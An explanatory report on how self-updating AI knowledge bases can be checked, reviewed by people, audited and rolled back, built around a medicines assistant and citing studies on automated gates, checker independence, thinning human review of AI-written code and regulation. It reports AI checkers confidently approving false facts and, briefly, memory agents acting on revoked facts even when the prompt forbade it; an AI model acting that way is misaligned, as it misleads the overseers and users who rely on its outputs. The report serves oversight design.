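The method depends on an outcome that a program can check, such as a database record or a passed software test. When the researchers used a language model's judgement instead, the share of everyday app tasks completed fell from 78.8% to 74.1%. The tests also require a lot of computation. Each proposal takes 80 task runs, because 40 probes are run both with and without the lesson, and the whole project used about 890,000 calls to language models. That much testing may be worthwhile for a rule about flights if an agent will book thousands of them, but few wikis could do it for every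 new sentence.

TEPA, the memory system that counts supporting and conflicting evidence, uses a version of the same idea that takes much less computation. Its fuller variant runs three trials before activating a memory. They check, in turn, that the memory helps with a relevant task, does no harm where it shouldn't apply, and leaves unrelated subjects alone. The memory must pass at least 60% of the trials, which means two of the three, and one of those must be the trial for helpfulness. A memory that affects unrelated subjects can therefore still be activated.

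These trials still helped in Zhou and colleagues' test of changing user preferences. A memory that always kept the newest value succeeded on 68.6% of tasks, and adding the trials raised that to 86.3%. The fuller TEPA system reached 91.0%. Most of its lead came after preferences had reversed, when its revocation rule removed memories that had once been correct. Trials before activation can't remove these memories, because the old preferences were still true when they were tested.

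### Checking a statement against its source

A test of usefulness can reject a true update. If the answer key for the 40 questions still gives 60 mg for citalopram, correcting the entry lowers the score. A gate that tests for truth needs evidence about the statement itself.

The most direct method is to give a language model the proposed entry and the passage it cites, and ask whether the passage supports the entry. This could catch the misread FDA notice, provided the checker does more than look for "60 mg" on the page. A second model with different instructions may be less likely to repeat the mistake. But this check doesn't test whether the source itself is right or current, so an entry copied accurately from an outdated blog post would pass.

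A source check can also miss what the entry leaves out. The FDA's notice supports the entry "The maximum dose of citalopram is 40 mg", but the entry omits the lower limit for older patients. To find such omissions, the checker has to list every condition in the source and look for each one in the entry.

Consistency checks compare an entry with other pages in the knowledge base. They could reveal that the assistant's table of maximum doses still gives 60 mg after the main page has changed. They don't show which page is right, and they find nothing if the system has copied the same false limit everywhere. The 709-page wiki mentioned earlier has about 251,000 pairs of pages to compare, so a practical system has to check a sample or only closely related pages.

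### The Error Book

After the wiki system in *Retrieval as Reasoning* writes new pages, it checks them with both ordinary code and a language model. The code looks for structural faults, such as links to pages that don't exist. The model compares claims with their cited sources and checks a sample of related pages for contradictions. The system records the errors they find in an "Error Book".

For each error, the system records a likely cause and writes a rule to prevent the error from recurring. One rule forbids adding an attribute to a person or thing unless the cited source supports it. The system includes these rules in its instructions for writing later pages. It then rechecks the faulty pages from time to time and closes the record if the error is gone. After misreading the citalopram notice, it might write a rule against taking dose limits from tables of test results, which could prevent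 the same mistake with other drugs.

The researchers built four wikis this way. Broken links and badly formatted references made up 58% to 84% of the errors the system found, unsupported facts 6% to 13%, and contradictions between pages 2% to 7%. These figures cover only detected errors, so they don't measure how many false statements remained. Contradictions are probably undercounted, since the system looked for them only in samples.

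Turning off the Error Book lowered the system's F1 scores, which measure how closely an answer's words match the correct answer, by 3.4 to 4.0 points on three question sets. The experiment removed the rules and the repairs together, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from correcting facts and how much from fixing links.

With the Error Book, code repairs structural faults before a page goes into the wiki, but the system publishes pages with unsupported facts and contradictions and has a language model repair them later. In the meantime, a doctor could read a false dose limit. The system could instead use the same checks to hold back any page with an unresolved content error. *Retrieval as Reasoning* also leaves the handling of stale facts to future work, so a page that accurately reports an outdated source would still pass.

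### When a model's confidence opens the gate

Some systems check stored facts against the web instead of a cited passage. *AutoVU-KG*, by Gader and Algergawy, does this for a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between two things, such as a company and its chief executive. A language model first sorts the types of link into those that can change and those that can't. For each changeable fact, the system searches the web and gives a model up to ten results with their titles and dates. The model gives an answer and rates its confidence as high, medium or low. The system replaces the old fact if confidence is high and otherwise sends the fact to a person.

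Three models were tested on several sets of facts from Wikidata. With web search, the models identified 87% to 93% of current chief executives correctly, but only 70% to 73% of the current leaders of international organisations. Nearly all their answers about central bank governors were right, though that set had only 25 facts.

The confidence ratings were a poor way to decide which answers needed human review. GPT-4o mini was wrong about the leaders of 26.6% of organisations and gave high confidence for 90.7% of these errors, so roughly 24% of all its answers were false and would have skipped review. Llama 3.1 was wrong slightly more often, at 29.9%, but gave high confidence for only 27.1% of its errors, so about 8% of its answers would have been false and unreviewed. Llama 3.1 would therefore have added fewer false statements to the knowledge base, despite being less accurate.

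Gader and Algergawy think the difference arose because GPT-4o mini's search tool used only one or a few sources, while Llama received about ten and could detect disagreements between them. These are old models, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but an owner would still need to measure how often a model is confident when it is wrong, because overall accuracy doesn't show this.

### Two checkers with the same outdated source

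Adding a second model as a checker will not catch an outdated dose if both checkers read the same outdated copy of the FDA's label. Their checks are not independent, so both will approve 60 mg even if they read the label correctly.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, simulated AI agents that proposed actions on computer systems, such as restarting a job or changing who has access to a file. Two checks had to approve each action before it went ahead. The researchers varied whether the second check used a different model, a different source of information, or both. The table shows how often both checks approved an unsafe action.

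| Second check | All types of fault | Shared source out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same source | 74.2% | 91.5% |
| Different model, same source | 62.9% | 81.7% |
| Same model, independent source | 33.3% | 9.8% |
| Different model, independent source | 22.9% | 7.3% |

Changing the source helped much more than changing the model. The second model alone approved 63.6% of unsafe actions when it read the shared source, so also requiring the first model's approval made almost no difference. Zheng and colleagues conclude that checks should count as one if their information comes from the same original source, even when different models run them. For citalopram, having one model fetch the FDA's current page again would be better than having three models vote on a saved copy.

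An independent source helps only if it is in good condition. When every source had problems, two different models with separate sources still approved 41.4% of unsafe actions. The best result in the table is also partly due to a checker that rejected too much. The second model rejected 62.8% of safe actions when it read the independent source, and a checker that strict would block many correct updates.

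The checking models had only about 4 billion parameters, and the result didn't hold for questions about company finances. One model rejected every answer. The other approved 17% of the wrong answers when it used the corrupted shared table and 20% when it used a correct one, because a better source can't help a checker that is unable to interpret the material.

### Changes made after the check

An entry can also change between the check and the write. Suppose a citalopram update has passed every test and is waiting to be written when the FDA publishes a further restriction, which another process adds to the entry. The older update could then overwrite the newer one.

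In a live database test, Zheng and colleagues changed the data just after the checks had finished. Two models that had approved an action based on the earlier data couldn't prevent the error, even with independent sources. The only method with no unsafe results in 216 trials checked every safety condition as part of the write, so the data couldn't change between the check and the write.

The simplest protection rejects an update if the page has changed at all since the system read it. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared such checks in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* and found that this can be far too strict. A check of the record's version number blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe after a harmless change. A check of the safety conditions themselves blocked none of these safe actions and stopped every unsafe action that the conditions covered, but it let through all five hazards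 that the conditions did not cover.

For the medicines assistant, a version check would reject a good update if somebody had corrected a spelling mistake on the wiki page in the meantime. A condition check could confirm that the stored limit is still 60 mg and the FDA's page still gives 40 mg, but it would not detect a new warning from a pharmacist that contradicted the update. Rerunning the tests whenever the wiki page's text has changed would be safer, and the extra test runs may be acceptable for a small wiki.

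### Which entries can be tested

An automatic gate works best when something outside the system can settle whether an entry is right, and the system can consult it again.

| Kind of entry | Usable test | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unit conversion or total | Recalculate it | Wrong starting figures |
| Software setting | Run the program with it | Failures on other versions |
| Official dose limit | Fetch the regulator's current page and compare | A condition that the checker also overlooks |
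| What a named study reported | Compare the entry with the study | Errors in the study |
| Instructions for the system's own work | Try them on tasks with checkable results | Rare situations outside the test |

Contested claims have no comparable test. In the earlier example of two studies that disagree about a drug's safety in pregnancy, a model can check that an entry describes each study accurately, but it has no reference answer for which study is right. Asking several models doesn't provide one, since they may have learned from the same papers. The system can still record that one study found a risk and the other did not, because that can be checked. A gate should reject an entry that turns these findings into "the drug is safe".

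The evidence needed to check a very recent claim is often not yet available, even if the claim has a definite answer. A source check would have passed the false story about the Chinese cargo plane, because *The Telegraph* had published it. The FDA's new dose limit was just as recent on the morning of the announcement, but the assistant could have checked it immediately against the FDA's own page. When there is no authoritative source to check, the system can hold the claim back or pass it to a person, who may be able to find better evidence.

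## Human review of continuous updates

A person can catch mistakes that automatic tests miss, such as an entry that leaves out the lower maximum dose of citalopram for older patients. But people read slowly, and a self-updating system can propose changes at any hour. The system's owner can have people review every change before it goes live, review only some changes, or approve the updating procedure in advance and let it run.

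### The work of reviewing every change

A knowledge base of 100,000 entries that each change twice a year on average produces about 548 updates a day. If a reviewer needs five minutes to open the source and compare it with the proposed entry, one day's updates take about 46 hours to review. Someone who reviews updates for six hours a day, 220 days a year, can review 15,840 of them, so the owner needs 13 reviewers to cover the year's 200,000.

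A slightly smaller team that can handle 500 updates a day leaves 48 unreviewed every day. After 78 days, about 3,750 are waiting and a new update spends seven and a half days in the queue, the longest delay worth accepting in the break-even example for facts that change this often. After a year, 17,500 are waiting and the delay is 35 days, long enough for about one in six of the facts to change again before anyone approves the update. If updates keep arriving faster than the team can review them, the queue grows without limit unless the system drops a waiting update when a newer one for the same entry arrives.

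Even a team with spare capacity can fall behind, because updates come in bursts. Suppose a regulator revises the labels for a whole class of drugs and 5,000 updates arrive at once. If the team can review 600 updates a day and routine updates take up 548 of those reviews, it has 52 a day left for the backlog and needs more than three months to clear it.

One new fact can affect many pages of a wiki, which gives reviewers more to check. They can avoid most of that extra work if they approve the fact once and an ordinary program copies it to each page. If a language model rewrites the pages instead, somebody has to read them all.

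Reviewers can also keep the queue short by spending less time on each update. One person clearing all 548 in an eight-hour day would have 53 seconds for each.

### What happened to review at a software company

Programmers have faced this problem since AI systems began writing much of their code. They usually propose a change in a pull request, which a colleague reads and approves before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

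The company's number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company made up much of the difference with automated reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
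| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

These shares, combined with the growth in volume, imply that about nine times as many changes as before had no human review. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, which is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The automated reviewers may have caught some of the mistakes that people used to catch.

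The number of reversals per developer rose by about 40%, but the number of pull requests rose faster, so a smaller share of them was reversed. This doesn't show that the missing human reviews were unnecessary. Developers reverse a change only if somebody notices a fault and decides to undo all of it, and He and colleagues point out that the measure misses defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. The company also had newer code and larger AI budgets than most, so its results may be better than others should expect.

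The owner of a knowledge base would find errors even harder to notice than faulty code, which often crashes or fails a test. A false dose limit can look normal to a doctor who has no reason to doubt it.

Human review has also become sparser in public software projects. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined pull requests from 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per line of code had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 level on pull requests that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% on those that didn't. Regular contributors' median code output rose by 183% over the same period. The same number of comments spread over 2.83 times as much code would bring the rate per line down to 35%, so reviewers may be putting in about as much effort as before on far more code.

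The closest parallel to a self-updating knowledge base is a group of 42 accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of pull requests in a quarter. At the lowest point, people reviewed fewer than 30% of these, compared with about 80% of ordinary pull requests with no sign of AI use. In a fixed set of active projects, people reviewed about 40% of these accounts' pull requests.

When people do review AI-written code, they seem to give it at least as much attention as other code. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same person, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. It also cites research showing that many AI-written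 pull requests get no review.

### Approval and deference

People approve most of what coding systems submit. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe et al., 2025) studied 567 pull requests that developers wrote with Anthropic's Claude Code. Project maintainers accepted 83.8% of them, more than half of those without changes. At the company He and colleagues studied, the acceptance rate for all pull requests fell from 91% to about 85%.

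A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers defer to the AI. If 85% of the AI's suggestions are good, reviewers should approve 85%. To detect deference, researchers need cases where they know the AI's suggestion is wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from a purported AI system, and deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

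Comparing a dose with a drug label is much easier than rating a scan, so the medicines assistant's reviewers would probably do better. But nearly a third of the suggestions in the experiment were wrong, while a pharmacist who has just approved 99 correct updates has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one.

Reviewers who defer to the system catch fewer errors, so their review justifies less delay. If 5% of updates are false and a reviewer catches 80% of the false ones, about 1% of the approved entries are false. This rises to 3.6% if the reviewer catches only 30%. For a fact that changes twice a year, the longest worthwhile delay then falls from seven and a half days to less than three.

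Reviewers increasingly rely on AI themselves. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. The results did not show that this removes the difficulty of reviewing so much AI-written code. AI reviewers also create work, since 89% of the developers checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid.

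Reviewers who rely on AI may also lose skill over time. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which using AI to learn a new programming library impaired developers' understanding and their ability to read and debug code. A pharmacist who read only a model's summary of each FDA notice might slowly become worse at reading the notices.

An owner can measure how closely reviewers are checking by mixing known false updates with the real ones. Software would have to keep any test updates that reviewers approve from going live. If the reviewers caught 40 out of 50, the owner could estimate their catch rate at 80%, give or take 11 points. When an update changes a drug dose, the owner could also have reviewers look up the dose on the label before they see the proposed one, so that they can't copy the system's answer. This would take little extra time for a single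 number.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a more demanding check for AI companies, called a comprehension audit. An independent auditor selects a piece of research and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they can. The proposal still needs a trial at a leading AI company. It has some support from an older experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation.

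### Wikipedia's mixture of methods

Wikipedia's volunteers have reviewed a constantly changing knowledge base since 2001. They let most edits appear immediately, then patrol a list of recent changes and undo the bad ones. This keeps articles fresh, but readers may see a false statement before an editor does.

Wikipedia editors usually remove obvious damage quickly. *Studying Cooperation and Conflict between Authors with History Flow Visualizations* (Viégas, Wattenberg and Dave, 2004) found that editors repaired half of the mass deletions in its data within 2.8 minutes. The average was 7.7 days, because a few deletions went unnoticed for a long time. Plausible falsehoods can also last much longer. In 2005, Wikipedia's biography of the journalist John Seigenthaler falsely linked him to the Kennedy assassinations for about four months.

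Programs do part of the patrolling on Wikipedia. ClueBot, which started in 2007, used simple rules to find vandalism, and its 2010 successor, ClueBot NG, uses machine learning. ORES, a separate service, began scoring the quality of edits in 2015 so that editors could check the most suspicious ones first. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) studied periods when ClueBot NG was down. Bad edits took almost twice as long to be removed, but human editors eventually removed most of what the program would have caught.

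Some editions of Wikipedia hold edits back until a trusted editor approves them. Co-founder Jimmy Wales urged the English edition to do this in January 2009, after vandals falsely reported the deaths of US senators Robert Byrd and Edward Kennedy. The German edition adopted the system for all its articles, so readers normally see the last approved version. The English edition tried it on selected articles in 2010, dropped it in 2011 and brought it back after a discussion in 2012, but by 2021 it was not using the system widely.

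Tran and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, compared 17 Wikipedia language editions and found that holding edits back was very effective at keeping low-quality changes from readers. It may have discouraged some people without accounts from contributing, but overall effects on the number and quality of edits were moderate at most. The result supports holding back risky changes when there are enough volunteers to review them. It doesn't show that this would work with one pharmacist and 548 updates a day.

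AI-written text has put more pressure on Wikipedia's editors, because a page generated in seconds takes much longer to check. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a news report from Taiwan, describes an article on a beetle that cited real German and French publications. Neither supported the text, and the French one was about a different species. A volunteer could discover this only by opening the sources. Editors can use AI detectors to find suspicious pages, but a high score alone doesn't justify deleting a page under the fast-track procedure.

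On 20 March 2026, the English edition of Wikipedia adopted a rule against using language models to generate or rewrite article content. Editors "were being overwhelmed" by reports of problems with AI text in the preceding months, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) explains that the previous rule had covered only new articles written from scratch. Editors may still use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use it to translate articles from other editions, subject to specific rules.

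The German edition had approved its own ban in February, with nearly two thirds of the vote, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. Wales told the news agency AFP in June that AI still wasn't reliable enough to edit articles directly. He said newer models invented less, but the problem remained "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

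The English edition has since added more automatic warnings. A filter introduced in December 2025 looks for possible AI-written text, and one added in September 2026 looks for citations that may have come from a chatbot. Since 24 September, the editing page has also warned people when they paste text containing hidden traces of a major chatbot.

Wikipedia's ban reduces the review load by excluding a whole class of changes, including some accurate and useful ones. The owner of a self-updating system can't do that without giving up the system. But the owner could apply the same principle by letting the system propose only as many changes as people can check.

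### Living medical guidelines

Medical guidelines change much more slowly, and expert panels traditionally revised a whole guideline every few years. *The Validity of Recommendations from Clinical Guidelines* (Martínez García et al., 2014) found that about one in five recommendations was out of date after three years.

In a living guideline, the panel can update each recommendation separately. A team searches for new studies continuously or at short intervals and adds the relevant ones to the earlier evidence. The panel reconsiders a recommendation if the new evidence might change it. Software can help find and sort the studies, but the panel decides what doctors should do.

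The World Health Organization (WHO) used this method for covid drugs. In June 2020, the British RECOVERY trial announced that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among seriously ill patients. The WHO published its recommendation on steroids about eleven weeks later, on 2 September. It recommended against the antiviral remdesivir in November 2020, then supported it in April 2022 for patients with milder illness at high risk of hospitalization.

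Eleven weeks is quick for a panel that must weigh evidence, deal with conflicts of interest and agree on wording, but it is a long time in an epidemic. The delay usually matters less in ordinary medicine. If a fifth of recommendations go out of date in three years, each one lasts about 13 years on average. With the earlier error rates of 5% and 1%, review would then be worthwhile even if it took about 200 days.

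The medicines assistant could use both speeds. A panel might decide which antidepressant the hospital should try first, since that means weighing conflicting studies. A single pharmacist could approve a new dose limit from the FDA the same day.

### Choosing which updates to review

Reviewing only some updates lets people focus on those where a mistake would do the most harm. In *From Scattered to Structured*, Keim and Kaplan (2026) plan such a system for knowledge about software design. An AI agent would monitor documents and code, update a knowledge base and settle minor contradictions itself. It would send serious ones to a software architect with a specific question, and ask for confirmation before removing outdated information or merging conflicting decisions. The plan is still untested. Keim and Kaplan expect difficulty in telling real contradictions from the agent's own reading errors,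 and false alarms would waste the architects' time.

A more formal scheme comes from Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, who write about AI agents in banks. They score the greatest possible harm from a wrong output on a scale from 1 to 10. An agent that only looks up information scores 1, one whose recommendations a person acts on scores 5, and one that can trade or grant credit without confirmation scores 10. A separate five-level scale describes human oversight:

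1. A person approves every action.
2. The action goes ahead after a set time unless a person stops it.
3. A person reviews a log of actions every day.
4. People see only the exceptions.
5. Nobody reviews individual actions.

The scales make it easy to see a bad combination, such as an agent at level 5 that can fill in prescriptions. Narayanan and Nagaraj have tested their framework only in a simulation with 17 agents, and its harm scores depend on human judgement.

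The medicines assistant needs to sort individual updates, because the same system may change a dose and correct a spelling mistake within a minute. Its rules might look like this:

| Update | Treatment |
|---|---|
| New dose limit, drug interaction or warning | A pharmacist approves it first |
| Deletion of an entry, or a merger of two entries | A pharmacist approves it first |
| Number more than twice or less than half the old one | A pharmacist approves it first |
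| New address for an unchanged source | Goes live, subject to random audits |
| Spelling or layout | Goes live, subject to random audits |

If 5% of the 548 daily updates needed approval, a pharmacist could review them in a little over two hours. The owner should also consider how quickly someone could correct a mistake and how many people would see it before then. A false entry that only one researcher reads is less urgent than the same entry in a table that every doctor in the hospital uses.

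Having an ordinary program apply these rules is safer than letting the language model decide which of its own updates need review. As the AutoVU-KG test showed, a model can be highly confident in most of its wrong answers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* reports that 25% of developers already used AI to decide which changes within their reviews deserved attention, and 13% used it to choose between pull requests.

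Whether an agent needs to ask before making a change can also depend on who will see it. The Claude Code version of Saboia Moreira and Sweet's wiki template lets the agent save changes to its own copy without asking each time, but doesn't give the same permission for sending them to the shared copy. Each log entry also names the person and the AI agent behind it, so a reviewer who finds a mistake knows whom to ask.

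### Random audits

The rules that sort updates for review can misclassify them. If a model changed the maximum dose in a table while "correcting the layout", the rules might send the update straight to the live wiki. Random audits can find mistakes like this because every update has some chance of being selected, however harmless it looks.

If a share *p* of updates is false and the auditor checks *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one false update is

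1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 1% false, 299 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The number rises quickly as errors become rarer.

| Share of updates that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |

Checking 30 updates a day would take one person two and a half hours and reach 299 in ten days. Reviewing the high-risk updates as well would bring the daily work to less than five hours, compared with 46 hours for reviewing everything.

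The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every false update. An auditor who misses 30% of them needs 427 checks for the same 95% chance. Auditors therefore need enough time to open the sources, and they should not see the system's rating of each update.

If the auditor finds no errors in 299 checks, the true share of false updates is probably below 1%, which would still allow nearly 2,000 among the 200,000 updates made in a year. If the auditor finds three, the best estimate is 1%, but the true share could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%. That range is too wide for the auditor to detect a modest change in quality from one fortnight to the next.

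An audit doesn't fix errors in the entries it leaves unchecked. It is mainly useful because a mistake can lead the auditor to its cause. If the system got a dose wrong because it misread a table of heart measurements, the auditor can search for every other dose that came from a similar table. The system's owner should decide before the audit what result will stop automatic updates, because it is tempting to explain away a bad result once people depend on the system.

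Bodkin and colleagues propose reviewing both a random sample and a sample chosen by warning signs, and keeping the two sets of results separate. Reviewers will find more errors per hour in the suspicious sample, but they can't use it to estimate how common errors are in the whole knowledge base.

### Approving the procedure in advance

The owner can also ask experts to approve the rules for updating instead of the updates themselves. For the medicines assistant, the rules might allow it to change dose limits for drugs already in the wiki, but only using the FDA's current labels and only if it states which patient group each limit applies to. The rules would also specify the tests, the size of the random audits and the number of errors that would stop the system. Adding a new source or a new type of medical advice would need fresh approval.

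In the US, a manufacturer of a medical device, including medical software, normally needs new authorisation from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has provided for predetermined change control plans, which manufacturers submit with the device. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without another application.

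The FDA published its final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It recommends three parts:

- A description of the planned changes, specific enough for the manufacturer to test each one.
- A protocol for making them, which covers the data, any retraining, the tests the new version must pass and how users will receive it.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another.

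The law refers to changes to a device, so it isn't limited to changes in a model's weights. If a knowledge base is part of an authorised device, an update to it could need approval or be covered by a plan. However, the guidance mainly addresses AI models and gives no separate rules for a knowledge base that changes hundreds of times a day. A manufacturer would probably have to describe types of update, because it can't list specific changes, such as next year's dose limits, in advance.

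The medicines assistant might not count as a medical device. US law excludes some software that supports doctors' decisions. One condition is that the doctor can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. An assistant that shows the relevant passage of the label has a stronger claim to this exclusion than one that fills in prescriptions automatically.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk AI systems. The maker must show that a system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market, and again after a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects whether the system meets those requirements or that alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the maker planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

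The definition covers changes to the whole AI system, so a change to the knowledge base could be a substantial modification even if the model stayed the same. Replacing a dose limit with the updated official one probably wouldn't count, because neither the system's purpose nor its compliance would change. Switching from a licensed medicines guide to the open web might. The Act doesn't specify whether a system with fixed weights and a changing knowledge base "continues to learn", so it is unclear whether its maker could rely on the rule for planned changes.

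Under another provision, makers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must deal with any such feedback loops. If this rule applies to changing knowledge bases, a system that writes its own answers back to its knowledge base and uses them as evidence would need safeguards against repeating its mistakes.

The Act also requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act doesn't clearly specify how much overseers need to understand. These provisions don't require a person to approve every update.

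None of these high-risk rules applies yet. *The National Law Review* reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

Banking rules in the US are less settled. Regulators there have long expected banks to validate and monitor the models they use, but their revised 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving", as Bodkin and colleagues report.

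Approving a procedure takes far less time than approving 200,000 updates, but one flaw in the procedure can affect thousands of entries. If the plan for the medicines assistant did not require entries to specify a patient group, the system could remove the lower limits for older patients from every drug page while following its instructions exactly. Reviewers would still need random audits to find such a flaw.

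The approval can also go out of date. Narayanan and Nagaraj warn that a company may replace the model behind an agent, or someone may change the documents the agent retrieves, without triggering the bank's checks. The plan's tests and error rates describe the system that the experts examined, so if the model or its sources change, automatic updating should stop until somebody has repeated the tests.

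## Undoing bad updates

When an audit finds a false dose limit, the owner can stop automatic updates at once, but the false limit stays in the wiki. Restoring an older copy would remove it, along with any good updates made since. Suppose a system that makes 548 updates a day misreads the FDA's notice on Monday morning, and a pharmacist notices on Thursday evening. By then the system has made about 2,200 updates. If 5% of them were false, restoring Sunday night's copy removes 110 false updates and about 2,080 good ones, so most of the entries it changes will be worse than before.

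Restoring only the citalopram page avoids that loss, but it leaves the wrong limit in the summaries and tables that copied it. Neither kind of restore undoes the answers and prescriptions based on that limit.

In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the harm such leftovers do. Their simulated supply-chain assistant stored facts about fictional companies and saved the conclusions it drew from them. When the researchers corrected the wrong facts but left the outdated conclusions in memory, the assistant answered 90.7% of the affected questions correctly. Removing those conclusions raised the figure to 99.6%. The harm was greater on a public test whose questions needed several lookups. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 55.3% of questions correctly when its memory still held an intermediate finding that an update had made wrong, and 92.1% when it had stored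 no intermediate finding.

### Records a rollback depends on

To undo a bad update properly, a system must have saved the earlier versions of each entry before anyone discovered the error. The ledgers described earlier provide these versions. The system must also stop using the bad version, which may not happen automatically. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested five major agent-memory systems by marking facts as revoked without deleting them. None withheld the revoked facts every time, and agents acted on them even when the prompt explicitly prohibited it. In one system, a single search setting determined whether behaviour was safe. Searching the same store again did not help, because it was not an independent check.

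A rollback also needs provenance links, which record the entries that a page or conclusion came from. Readers usually use these links to trace a claim to its source, but a rollback uses them to find everything the system wrote from a bad source. Each link should name the version as well as the page. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the table of maximum doses used the version of the citalopram page from before or after the error.

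Finally, the system needs to log which entries it used for each answer or action. The pharmacist might then find that 14 answers between Monday and Thursday used the false limit and that three led to prescriptions. Otherwise, the pharmacist might have to contact everyone who asked about antidepressants that week. Repeating the doctors' questions on Thursday wouldn't reliably show which answers used the false limit, because the search may now return different entries.

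### How rarely systems offer rollback

Ding and colleagues include that log among the conditions that a system with lasting memory should meet. Their rollback condition requires every action to link to the records that justified it, so that a bad record can be traced to a limited set of decisions to repair. Their deletion condition requires that removing a record also removes it from summaries, search vectors, saved prompts and anything else derived from it. Someone should be able to verify the removal across the whole store.

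One survey sorted 435 works by the stages of memory each covered, to see what researchers had built. A work could count towards several stages.

| Stage | Works that deal with it |
|---|---|
| Retrieve | 269 |
| Write | 200 |
| Update | 127 |
| Audit | 88 |
| Forget | 66 |
| Rollback | 27 |

Of the works Ding and colleagues chose through their own searches, only about 6% offered any form of rollback, while 62% dealt with retrieval. These percentages don't describe the whole field. But many of the searches looked specifically for work on rollback, deletion and permissions, so the gap probably isn't due to a failure to look.

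The 27 works also cover three different abilities: restoring a stored fact, reversing a half-finished task, and undoing something that has already happened outside the system. The last is the hardest and, according to the survey, the rarest. None of the 435 works reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information had become unreliable, or what resources it required.

### Withdrawing a conclusion when its support goes

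AI researchers worked on a large part of this problem long before language models. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program that stores each belief with its justifications, the sets of other beliefs it rests on. In the simplest case, a belief is "in" if every belief in at least one of its justifications is in, and "out" otherwise. When a premise goes out, the program relabels the beliefs that depend on it but keeps them on record, so they can come back if somebody restores the premise.

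Suppose the medicines assistant's notes on a new sleeping pill draw on Study A, an independent Study B and the hospital's price list. Then a journal retracts Study A.

| Conclusion | What supports it | After the retraction |
|---|---|---|
| The pill makes older patients unsteady | Study A, or Study B | In, because Study B is enough |
| Older patients need a warning about falls | The conclusion about unsteadiness | In |
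| The pill shortens hospital stays | Study A | Out, because nothing else supports it |
| The pill saves the hospital money | Shorter stays and the price list together | Out, because it needed both |

Deleting everything that cited Study A would have removed a useful warning. Keeping everything that still had a valid source would have kept the claim about saving money, because the price list it also relied on hasn't changed. The system therefore has to record whether either source is enough to support a conclusion or whether the conclusion needs both.

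Some modern repair methods don check whether the remaining sources fully support a step. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps an affected step if it cites at least one unaffected source. The paper calls this rule deliberately lenient and acknowledges that it would keep both the destination and the budget of a travel plan even when the remaining source supports only the destination.

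Circular support is another danger. If the assistant had counted its own summary as evidence for the claim about unsteadiness, and a journal then retracted Study B as well, the claim and the summary would both stay in the knowledge base because they supported each other, even though no study supported either. Doyle's program avoids this by accepting only support that traces back to premises without circularity. Wang and colleagues similarly don't let affected items count as support for one another.

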